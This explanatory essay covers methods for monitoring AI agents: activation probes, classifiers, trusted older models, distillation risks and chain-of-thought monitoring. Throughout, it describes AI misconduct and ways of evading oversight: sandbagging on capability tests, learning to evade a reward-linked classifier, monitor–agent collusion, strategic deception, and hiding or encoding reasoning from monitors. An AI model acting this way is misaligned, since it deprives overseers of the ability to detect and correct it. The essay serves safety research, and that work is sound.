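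Long inputs are difficult for general models as well as for probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller general model, missed 55% of the long attacks when Kramár and colleagues prompted it to look for them. A general model can apply a written instruction to a kind of text it wasn't trained to classify, but it may still miss one bad request in a million tokens.

The windowed probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, even though the training data included some. It also missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, only slightly fewer than the 47.6% that the plain linear probe missed. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

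Anthropic has worked on similar methods for its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Kramár and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe backed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone. A successor published in 2026 reads activations from every layer of the monitored model, while the Gemini probes read only one.

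### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues gave their probes the broader task of detecting high-stakes conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. Such conversations may be entirely legitimate, so a flag is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of wrongdoing.

The researchers trained the probes on artificial examples and tested them on six other collections of text, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and tasks that involved calling tools. The probe design that did best on the development data had an average AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

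The probes would be less useful in practice than their AUROC suggests, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes texts in the test data, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

Half of the texts in each test collection were high-stakes, so about 98% of the texts flagged by a probe with these error rates would be high-stakes. In the invented company with a million actions a day, a reviewer with the same rates would catch 43 of the 100 harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. McKenzie and colleagues say that neither their probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes cases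 on to a more expensive model.

Averaging worked better in this study than it did on long cyberattacks. The three designs that took every token into account beat those that relied on the highest-scoring token or the last one. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, while a cyberattack request can be a single sentence among thousands of lines of code. An agent's misconduct could be one command that sends a password to a stranger, or twenty small changes that together disable a safeguard, and a probe that suits one may miss the other.

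Training a probe on real examples from the setting where it will be used helps a lot. Adding only 32 of them to the training data noticeably improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Artificial examples still helped even when the researchers had 256 real ones.

### What follows from having no goals

A linear probe cannot plan against its operators, because a weighted average cannot store a plan. This is a strong reason to rule out deliberate betrayal without testing how capable the probe is. But anything the probe's verdicts depend on could still be wrong.

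Narrow classifiers depend first on their labels. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the training examples, scored how high the stakes were, and labelled the test data. A probe trained this way learns to reproduce GPT-4o's judgement. It is therefore not strictly a trust anchor, because an operator who relies on the probe also relies on GPT-4o.

Having a model label the training examples hardly matters when the probe judges whether medical advice is high-stakes. It would matter if a company had its newest model label examples of sabotage and then used the resulting probe to monitor the same model. If the model had labelled one type of sabotage as harmless, the probe would learn to let it through, even though the probe itself has no goals. The Gemini study avoids this problem for short attacks because human experts labelled them, although experts make mistakes too. Kramár and colleagues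 suspect that labelling errors account for some of their poor results.

A test that uses the same source of labels cannot reveal such errors. Suppose the labeller marks every upload to a certain file-sharing site as a harmless backup. The probe learns to ignore these uploads, the test counts each ignored upload as a correct answer, and the measured miss rate stays low. McKenzie and colleagues checked part of GPT-4o's work by hand and found that their labels mostly agreed with it. They had also discarded texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Discarding these texts makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than classifying real traffic.

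Labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure a good classifier. In the running example, the false alarm rate had to be as low as 0.01% for about half of the alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier is this good, an operator would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm. If one in a thousand of the examples labeled harmless were actually harmful, a perfect classifier would flag them and appear to have a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

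The second weakness is that a narrow classifier recognises only the kinds of harm it was trained to detect. One trained on data theft and deleted files might give a low score to an agent that quietly weakens a test so that faulty code passes. Operators can tell a general model in one sentence to look for weakened tests as well, but to extend a narrow classifier, someone has to think of the new harm and then collect examples of it.

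A probe also depends on the model it judges, because its weight vector is meaningful only for the activations of the model it was trained on. After that model is updated, the same vector may detect something else, so operators have to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it. A text classifier that reads the agent's commands does not have this problem, because a command to delete a database looks the same whichever model wrote it.

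Some harmful actions may also be harder to detect from activations. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it has confused two servers may represent the action as routine cleanup. A probe that looks for signs of harmful intent would then find nothing, although the damage would be the same as if the agent had meant harm. A fixed rule protecting production databases would easily catch this case.

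### From users' misuse to an agent's misconduct

The Gemini probes are designed to detect harmful requests from users, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well a probe would catch a misaligned agent. Kramár and colleagues studied only the model's inputs and call training probes on its outputs an important direction for future work. They also did not test whether a probe can raise an alarm partway through a response. A misaligned agent might start from an innocent request, such as tidying up a deployment script, and do the harm in its own commands several steps later.

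Actions are also harder to label than requests. A security expert can usually recognise a request for help with an attack from its wording, although some are hard to distinguish from legitimate questions. The right label for a command such as deleting a branch often depends on context, so identical commands may need opposite labels, and a classifier that sees only the command cannot label both correctly.

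Training examples of sabotage are also scarce. Experts can write attack requests, and a company can collect real ones from its users. Recorded cases of sabotage that an agent chose and concealed are much rarer. Developers can instruct a model to commit sabotage and train a probe on its activations, but a model following that instruction may differ internally from one pursuing its own aim. McKenzie and colleagues note that their results without real examples suggest how probes would perform when such data is scarce. Those lower results are therefore more relevant to sabotage, since the 32 real examples that improved the probes may not be available.

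The difficulty with long inputs and multiple turns probably carries over to agents. An agent working on software can produce a long record of commands, file contents and error messages, and any harmful step may be a tiny part of it. A probe that works well on single prompts could do much worse on such records, as the linear probe did on long inputs.

Probes might be especially useful for detecting deception by the model itself. A model that knowingly gives a false account presumably has to represent both the truth and the false version, and a probe might pick up the difference. Both teams cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes detected strategic deception. But a probe that detects lies could still miss sabotage, because an agent can do harm without saying anything false.

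Anthropic now uses a classifier on the behaviour of its own unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for successful ones. During the pause, the company built a classifier to monitor the environments used in this training. Most of the training has since resumed, but some environments still need human review, and others need an updated classifier.

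If a flag reduces a model's reward during training, the model can improve its reward by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the classifier does not recognise. Over many attempts, this can teach evasion to a model that had no plan to evade anything, a problem that does not arise when a finished model answers users. If the classifier is a probe, training could also change the activations it reads. Anthropic modified its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The cautious course is to keep the classifier's verdicts out of the reward and use them only to alert people, although some bad behaviour may then keep earning rewards until somebody responds.

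### When the classifier is not running

A classifier's published catch rate applies only to the actions it reads. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions it reads but reads only 80% of an agent's actions, it catches 72% of harmful actions overall, assuming harm is spread evenly. The overall rate is lower if the actions it doesn't read are those where agents have the most freedom.

Such gaps can arise without anyone deciding to take a risk. An engineer may switch off a classifier for a test and forget to switch it back on, or a team may start running agents through a new internal system that was never connected to the classifier. Probes can also fail if the software that runs the agent doesn't pass them the agent's activations. A probe can keep producing scores after a model update has made them meaningless.

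The more accurate a classifier is, the harder it may be to notice that it has stopped working. The reviewer in the running example raises about 10,000 alarms a day, so people would notice a morning without any. Suppose instead that a small team's agents take 1,000 actions a day, that one in 10,000 is harmful, and that the team's classifier catches 90% of harmful actions with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The team should expect about 1.3 alarms a week. If the alarms occur independently, roughly one week in four will pass without any, even when the classifier is working normally. The team would need more than two weeks without an alarm before this was strong evidence of a fault.

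Operators can find out sooner that a classifier has stopped working by regularly sending a known harmful example through the same path as real actions, without letting it run. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar planted errors for human reviewers, but here the main purpose is to check that the classifier is connected and that its scores still make sense. Each path needs its own test, since a successful test in the public product doesn't show that the classifier works in an internal tool.

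Operators also have to decide what happens to an action when the classifier returns no verdict. If the system blocks the action, a broken classifier stops the agents' work and somebody notices quickly. If the system lets it through, work continues and the outage may go unnoticed for months. Blocking is safer for actions that can't be undone, though it gives engineers under time pressure a reason to bypass the check.

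Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended. It has also extended its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Some activity is still outside this monitoring, and an operator needs to know how much to work out the real catch rate.

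## Why would an older model be trusted, and when does the reason lapse?

Unlike a linear probe, a general-purpose model may be able to plan, so operators need another reason to trust it. The argument for trusting an older model is that it is too weak to work against its operators in secret. It runs as follows:

1. To sabotage its operators deliberately, a monitor would have to understand its situation, make a plan and hide that plan whenever people tested it.
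2. Tests show that this model cannot do so.
3. Any harmful action it lets through is therefore an honest mistake.
4. Operators can measure how often it makes honest mistakes by running it on known cases.

Suppose an agent tries to send customer records to a stranger's server. To help it without being caught in testing, the monitor would have to recognise the theft, work out that the case was real, and approve it while still flagging similar thefts in tests. If it cannot tell tests from real work, it will approve such thefts in both, and its miss rate in tests will reveal the problem.

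A new model could be loyal and still not qualify as trusted, because nobody could show that it was loyal. In the comments under *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, the author accepts that a model can be both aligned and untrusted.

### What the tests support

The same essay proposes a multiple-choice quiz, with questions about how a hostile AI should time its betrayal and about the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code people read before running it. A low score supports the claim that the model cannot plan sabotage or understand its situation. Planted examples of sabotage, by contrast, measure how often the monitor makes mistakes.

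The premise that sabotage requires these abilities depends on threat modelling, in which researchers work out how a model could cause harm and what abilities it would need. Neither kind of test shows that the premise is true. *DeepMind safety case review* explains that Google DeepMind uses threat modelling and earlier research to argue that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, and uses test results to argue that its model lacks at least one of them. The review points out that these tests are proxy tasks, which stand in for real sabotage.

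Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. In one situational awareness challenge, a configuration file limits the agent to outputs too short for its task, and the agent has to notice this and edit the file. In one stealth challenge, the agent handles customer-support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so an agent scores best by working out when it can break the rules undetected.

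Google concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it might significantly undermine human control. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* describes the next assessment, in which Google reported gains but judged Gemini 3.1 Pro too inconsistent to qualify. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that, without mitigations, its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the stealth and situational awareness level. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *Gemini 4 Argon*, from the summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

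An operator using Google's assessments could therefore still make the incapability argument for Gemini 3 Pro, but would struggle to make it for Argon. No sharp boundary separates the two models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes the definition of the level as vague and the framework as unclear about which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it.

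Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) similarly claims that the model has weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, based on tests of sabotage, deliberate underperformance in research, and strategies for subverting oversight. Anthropic added that it was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability.

These tests suit agents better than monitors. An agent sabotaging a research project may have to hide its work over hundreds of steps, while a monitor helping it only has to withhold one flag at the right moment, which probably takes much less stealth. A score of 1 out of 4 is therefore weaker evidence about a monitor than about an agent, and situational awareness matters more.

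Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Since the model sometimes deceives, trusting it because it lacks these abilities depends heavily on the tests being right.

### Failing on purpose

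A model that wanted operators to trust it could deliberately do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* proposes training the model on the test questions with their correct answers. This should bring out any ability the model has to answer them, and the model would find it very hard to resist the training deliberately.

That reply works well for a quiz but less well for a long task with no answer key. For its challenges, Google DeepMind instead ran 50 attempts and gave the model a scaffold, software around the model that helps it plan and use its context. Both methods help a model that is trying to succeed.

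Sandbagging also requires some of the ability the tests are meant to detect, since the model has to recognise the test and see a reason to fail it. A very weak model can't do this. The sandbagging objection is much more serious for a model just below the threshold, because recognising a contrived test is easier than carrying out months of concealed sabotage.

Comparing a model with its predecessors can reveal suspicious scores. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on most of the stealth challenges but much worse on one called Oversight Pattern. The drop could have an innocent explanation, such as a change in training that made the model less inclined to exploit gaps in supervision, but it shows why a low score alone does not prove that a model cannot do the task.

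Recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to hold back. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a situation was contrived, typically because it treated the situation as a puzzle to solve unconventionally. That attitude would make a capability test more informative, because the model would be trying to win. But developers cannot count on it, and thezvi reports that awareness of evaluations is much higher in Argon. A decline in how often models mention tests would not be reassuring either, because a model could notice a test and not say so.

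Age is a small reason to trust an older model. If its training data ended before researchers published a test, the model can't have learned from that data what the test looks for.

### Cooperating without a plan

A monitor might help the agent without deciding to. One commenter on *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* notes that language models learn by imitating human writing, and that people often pretend to be more committed to their employer's goals than they are. A model could learn deceptive behaviour from that writing even if it couldn't work out a deceptive strategy itself. Similarly, a monitor might have learned to be lenient with colleagues, or might overlook a fault because it would have written the same code.

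Unplanned leniency should appear in tests as well as in real work, because it doesn't depend on the monitor telling the two apart. The measured miss rate would then include it. This holds only if the test cases resemble what the real agent would do. If the monitor is lenient only towards the agent's particular style, tests that use sabotage written by people will not reveal it. Operators should therefore have the current agent write some of the test attacks, and repeat the test when they change agents.

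They can also measure whether two models can coordinate without communicating. For example, an experimenter could reward the monitor and the agent if they independently pick the same word from a list. The essay recommends measuring this ability in untrusted models and assuming only that much coordination when testing a safety plan. The same test would work for a monitor paired with an agent. Poor results would be evidence that the two are less likely to be capable of sophisticated cooperation, though good results would not prove that they would cooperate on sabotage.

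### Better tools and longer reasoning

A model that fails a test today might later pass it with the same weights if it had better software around it or more time to reason. The first result would then have understated the model's abilities.

The essay originally dismissed this worry for deceptive planning, on the assumption that a model would have to work out its strategy in a single forward pass (one run through the network, producing one token), where external tools could not help. A commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to spread its planning over many forward passes, and the author agreed that the argument fails if the model has a scratchpad that people cannot read.

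People who can read the monitor's reasoning may be able to spot a plan in it. This safeguard is weaker for the newest models. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

Developers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by giving it more help during tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to seek appropriate scaffolding and inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. But developers can't test a model with methods that haven't been invented yet.

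Operators have more control over how they use the monitor. They can give it the same tools and reasoning limit that it had in the tests, and no memory between verdicts. Without memory, it can't wait for a better opportunity or keep track of what it has already let through. Improved scaffolding elsewhere doesn't matter if the monitor never gets it. If an operator later adds a web browser or doubles the reasoning limit, the old test results no longer support trusting the monitor, and someone has to rerun the tests.

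### Traits that pass through distillation

A small model can be weak without being old. Developers often make small models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher is the agent under review, or a closely related model, the student may pick up its other traits along with its skills.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they gave the teacher an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data did not mention cats. They then trained the student on the numbers and asked for its favourite animal, and it sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

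*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 review, warns that a student model is likely to inherit malicious traits too, and that removing examples by their meaning is not enough to prevent this.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that still has the starting weights, and that training pushes to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, takes a step

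step = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, so that Δ · step = η |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The student's step therefore never points away from the change in the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. With different starting weights, the student has a different *J*, and this guarantee disappears. The early experiments accordingly found no transfer between models with different origins.

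Later work found some. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes training small open models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. It compares each student with control students taught by a model without that preference. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain when it did.

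| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

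Transfer between different models was usually much weaker, but it occurred far more often than chance would explain. The largest gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. The medians in the last column leave out all the runs that failed to beat the controls, so the average effect was smaller than those medians.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, so the effect does not require LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed addition to its activations that pushes its behaviour in one direction.

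Numbers are a hard test because they carry little meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training queries covered a broad range of subjects, as they would in ordinary distillation. Tang and colleagues also tried a method closer to industrial practice, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word. This method transferred traits more consistently and with less training.

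A favourite animal is very different from a disposition to cover up sabotage. Even if a student model did inherit such a disposition, the student might be too weak to act on it strategically, and the incapability argument would still apply. Distillation more directly threatens the assumption that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the agent's behaviour. A student that inherits its teacher's relaxed attitude to disabled tests could approve them without any plan to deceive, and would do so in exactly the cases where the teacher disables them.

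Testing the student for only one suspected trait may miss others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's. Testing the teacher also has limits. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the teacher's training documents in the first person strengthened the teacher's own preference but reduced how much of it passed to the student.

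The safer choice is a model that developers finished before they trained the agent, because it can't have learned from the agent's outputs. A "mini" version of the current agent doesn't qualify. Even an older model may not be independent of the agent, because the agent may have learned from its outputs, or developers may have built both from the same base model. Operators need to know how both models were trained, but developers don't always publish that.

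### What frozen weights preserve

An older model's weights no longer change, so last year's test results still apply if its instructions and tools are also the same. People also learn more about its mistakes with every month of use. When its catch rate drops, operators can look for the cause in the agent or its tasks, since the reviewer hasn't changed.

The drawback of an older model is that its training data is out of date. Even Argon's training data ended in March 2026, about half a year before Google announced the model, and a two-year-old monitor's training data includes nothing about tools released in those two years. If a new deployment tool has an option that turns off logging, the monitor may classify it as harmless. Operators can add the tool's documentation to the monitor's instructions, but someone has to realise that the monitor needs it.

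An old model can also become unavailable. When a developer withdraws a model from its service, operators who rent it lose both the model and the record of tests that justified trusting it. They can avoid this by using a model they can download and run themselves.

### How quickly the gap grows

The reason to trust a frozen model can survive for years, but the model becomes less useful as agents improve. One measure of this is the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that agents' horizons double every *d* months while the strongest trusted model stays the same. If the agent and the monitor start out equal, then after *t* months

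agent's horizon / monitor's horizon = 2^(*t*/*d*)

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a new agent could handle tasks 8 times (2³) as long as a one-year-old monitor can, and 64 times (2⁶) as long as a two-year-old monitor can. A two-year-old monitor that can handle one-hour tasks would be reviewing an agent that handles 64-hour tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, the ratios would be about 3 and 11.

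Nobody can currently check the upper end of this calculation well. METR, a research organisation that measures task horizons, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks do not give reliable values above 16 hours. It had already estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Operators can close the gap by moving to a newer trusted model whenever one fails the stealth and situational awareness tests as clearly as the old one did. The ratio grows without limit only once new models stop failing these tests, and Google's assessment of Argon suggests that frontier models may be close to that point. Some operators may then prefer the newest model as a monitor because it can follow the agent's work, even though they cannot rule out that it is scheming.

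Horizons measure how well a model does a task, and checking can be much easier than doing, so a ratio of 64 does not mean that the monitor misses 64 times as much. A weak model can recognise a command that uploads a password file even if it could never have found the password, but it is more likely to miss a subtle flaw in a program that it could not have written.

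## How much of a stronger agent's misconduct can an older model see?

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that the main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at its maximum reasoning effort. The monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning. Older models also read the full record of every agent run, but they were not the main reviewers.

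A reader of OpenAI's post objected that a model that had begun scheming would not report itself. The post's author agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought the most powerful models were still the best main monitors for now, because the misconduct OpenAI mostly saw came from agents obsessed with completing their task or appearing to complete it. Such an agent has no obvious motive to shield another agent.

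The reply depends on none of the models scheming, and much of the evidence for that came from the monitor itself. OpenAI had not detected any real sabotage or scheming, but a scheming monitor would have produced the same result. The monitor had also flagged everything that employees reported independently, which suggests that it catches misconduct people notice but reveals little about sabotage designed to escape their notice.

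An operator who relied only on the older models would avoid this problem but would miss some misconduct that the newest model can recognise. How much they would miss depends on the capability gap, what the monitor can read and the kind of misconduct.

### What a wider gap costs

METR found in January 2026 that catch rates rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had already tried to express this relationship as a formula. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misconduct, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model received a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

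chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Here *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard's chance falls to 24%, and at 400 points it is 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The slopes matter most for an older monitor because they determine how much a stronger opponent gains from its extra ability.

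| Game | The Guard's task | Which role improves with general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among the players | Both, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models argue | Guards only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | Both, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
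| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping a fictional company | Mostly Guards | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is close to useless. The low figure for Wargames needs a different explanation. More capable Houdinis did hardly any better in that game, so it probably favours the Houdini whatever the gap in capability.

The last column covers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. It does not cover a weak model directly reviewing a much stronger one. Every step has to succeed, and the figures assume the best number of steps. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but they also mean more steps that could fail.

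For example, suppose both roles gain one game point per point of general ability. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability are evenly matched, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed about 6% of the time (24% × 24%). If Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, crossing the same gap succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three. Nesting therefore helps only when Guards already have an advantage at equal ability. Operators would trust the models in the middle only because an older model had approved them, so those models would not be trust anchors.

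### How far the games resemble monitoring

Backdoor Code most closely resembles real monitoring. A Houdini inserts a fault into a solution to a programming problem. The program must still pass its original tests but fail on an input that the Houdini chooses. The Guard then reads the code, without its comments, and decides whether it is suspicious.

Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis won more often because they produced working faults more often. They were no more likely to get a working fault past the Guard. This is encouraging for older monitors, but the faults were often obvious to people, and real attacks can spread across several files. The Houdinis were also following a prompt and had no training in concealment.

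The 10.0% for this game is a prediction from fitted lines. In the matches the researchers ran, even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The prediction presumably extends the lines to Houdinis stronger than any tested.

The other games differ more from monitoring. A judge in Debate hears from an opponent whose job is to expose false claims, while a monitor usually gets only the agent's account. In Wargames another model decides whether the escape succeeded, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. An operator needs to know the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate, and none of the percentages measures that. The 10.0% figure is therefore not a sound basis for planning, though the games do support the conclusion that a capability gap can hurt oversight and that the damage varies greatly between tasks.

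### Reading the agent's reasoning

The Guard in Backdoor Code could read only the program. OpenAI's monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this text helps, using 13 evaluations of three kinds.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the agent's situation, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behavior. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the agent used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict a fact about the result that researchers can check directly, such as whether the agent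 cheated on a coding task.

The study scores monitoring with a measure called g-mean². The g-mean of a classifier is normally the geometric mean of its catch rate *c* and the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. With false alarm rate *f*, the square is

g-mean² = *c* × (1 − *f*)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The reviewer in the running example, with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would score 0.89. Reducing its false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the score only to 0.90, although the share of its alarms that are real would rise from 0.9% to 47%. The measure is good for comparing what monitors can detect, but a monitor with a high score may still be unusable when misconduct is rare.

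In almost every setting, monitors that read an agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and answers. One clear exception was a test of sycophancy (changing behaviour to please the user), where the reasoning helped monitors very little. Agents that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

OpenAI also had many models monitor GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, which supports the author's preference for the newest model. But monitors that could reason also improved when they had more computation for reasoning. In a test on a smaller agent, o4-mini, the monitor improved faster with added computation when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers.

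An operator can make up for some of an older monitor's weakness by letting it think for longer, if the monitor is a reasoning model and still fails the stealth and situational awareness tests at the higher reasoning limit.

Operators can also narrow the gap by changing how they run and question the agent. OpenAI found that a smaller agent reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the added cost a "monitorability tax". Monitoring also improved when the agent was asked follow-up questions after it had finished, such as whether it had done anything sketchy. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer and not its new reasoning.

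### Why the reasoning narrows the gap

A monitor that sees only actions has to work out what each one does and why the agent might have taken it. Suppose an agent writes a program that generates encryption keys and deliberately uses a predictable source of random numbers. The monitor has to know some cryptography to notice this from the code, but if the agent writes in its reasoning that the keys will be easy to guess, the monitor only has to understand that sentence.

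An older model can catch a stronger agent's misconduct by reading its chain of thought only if the agent had to think about the harm and did so in words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that for monitoring to be effective, whenever a model succeeds at a misaligned action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in a form the monitor can read. The model could defeat this by encoding its reasoning or not writing it down.

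Some harmful actions, such as deleting a folder with one familiar command, need no reasoning. Many of these are easy to recognise from the command itself, so reading an agent's actions and reading its reasoning each catch some misconduct that the other misses. Sabotage is hard to catch when it is too complex for the monitor to follow but easy enough for the agent to carry out without writing down a plan.

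*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes between models that need to reason in text and models that only tend to. Most evaluations use simple questions and answers and don't separate the two. An older monitor has a dependable source of evidence if the agent can't do complex sabotage without writing out its plan. But if writing it out is only a habit, further training could remove it without making the agent less capable.

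### Why this help may not last

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examined this prospect for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drawing on published research and interviews with 25 experts. They judge the chain of thought to be the most informative monitoring signal at present, but already under significant pressure. They found more than twenty ways oversight in general could get worse.

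A larger model does more computation per token, so it can work out more internally without putting it into words. A bigger change would be latent reasoning, in which a model does all its reasoning in internal states. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if such models replaced today's, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear. The experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

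OpenAI's measurements were more reassuring. Across two of its large reinforcement learning runs, training did not meaningfully reduce how much the reasoning revealed, and early training increased it. But these were only two runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones could have a different effect. The results are compatible with Taylor and colleagues' forecast, because OpenAI measured models from 2025 and the forecast concerns what may happen before AI research is fully automated. Gemini 4 Argon's reported ability to defeat monitoring of its reasoning suggests that the concern is no longer hypothetical.

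Losing readable reasoning would probably hurt an older monitor most. The newest model could still rely on its understanding of the agent's commands, while the older one would have to judge work it might not be able to do itself. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum for oversight. It works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but they don't consider it sufficient by itself. The loss of readable reasoning could also be hard to notice, because UK AISI points out that many of the properties that make oversight possible are not routinely tracked.

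### Better procedures for weak monitors

An operator who can't use a stronger monitor can change how the existing one reviews the agent. *No One Monitor Fits All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared five strategies with five monitor models on two kinds of task. Some strategies involved questioning the agent, and others had models debate whether it had misbehaved.

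No strategy was best for every monitor. GPT-5 did well just by reading the transcript. The older GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUROC from "blind debate", in which the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and not the agent's transcript. Since a perfect score is 1, GPT-4o must have started at 0.69 or below. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini improved less, whatever the strategy. An operator whose trusted model is very weak therefore can't expect a better procedure to make up for that weakness.

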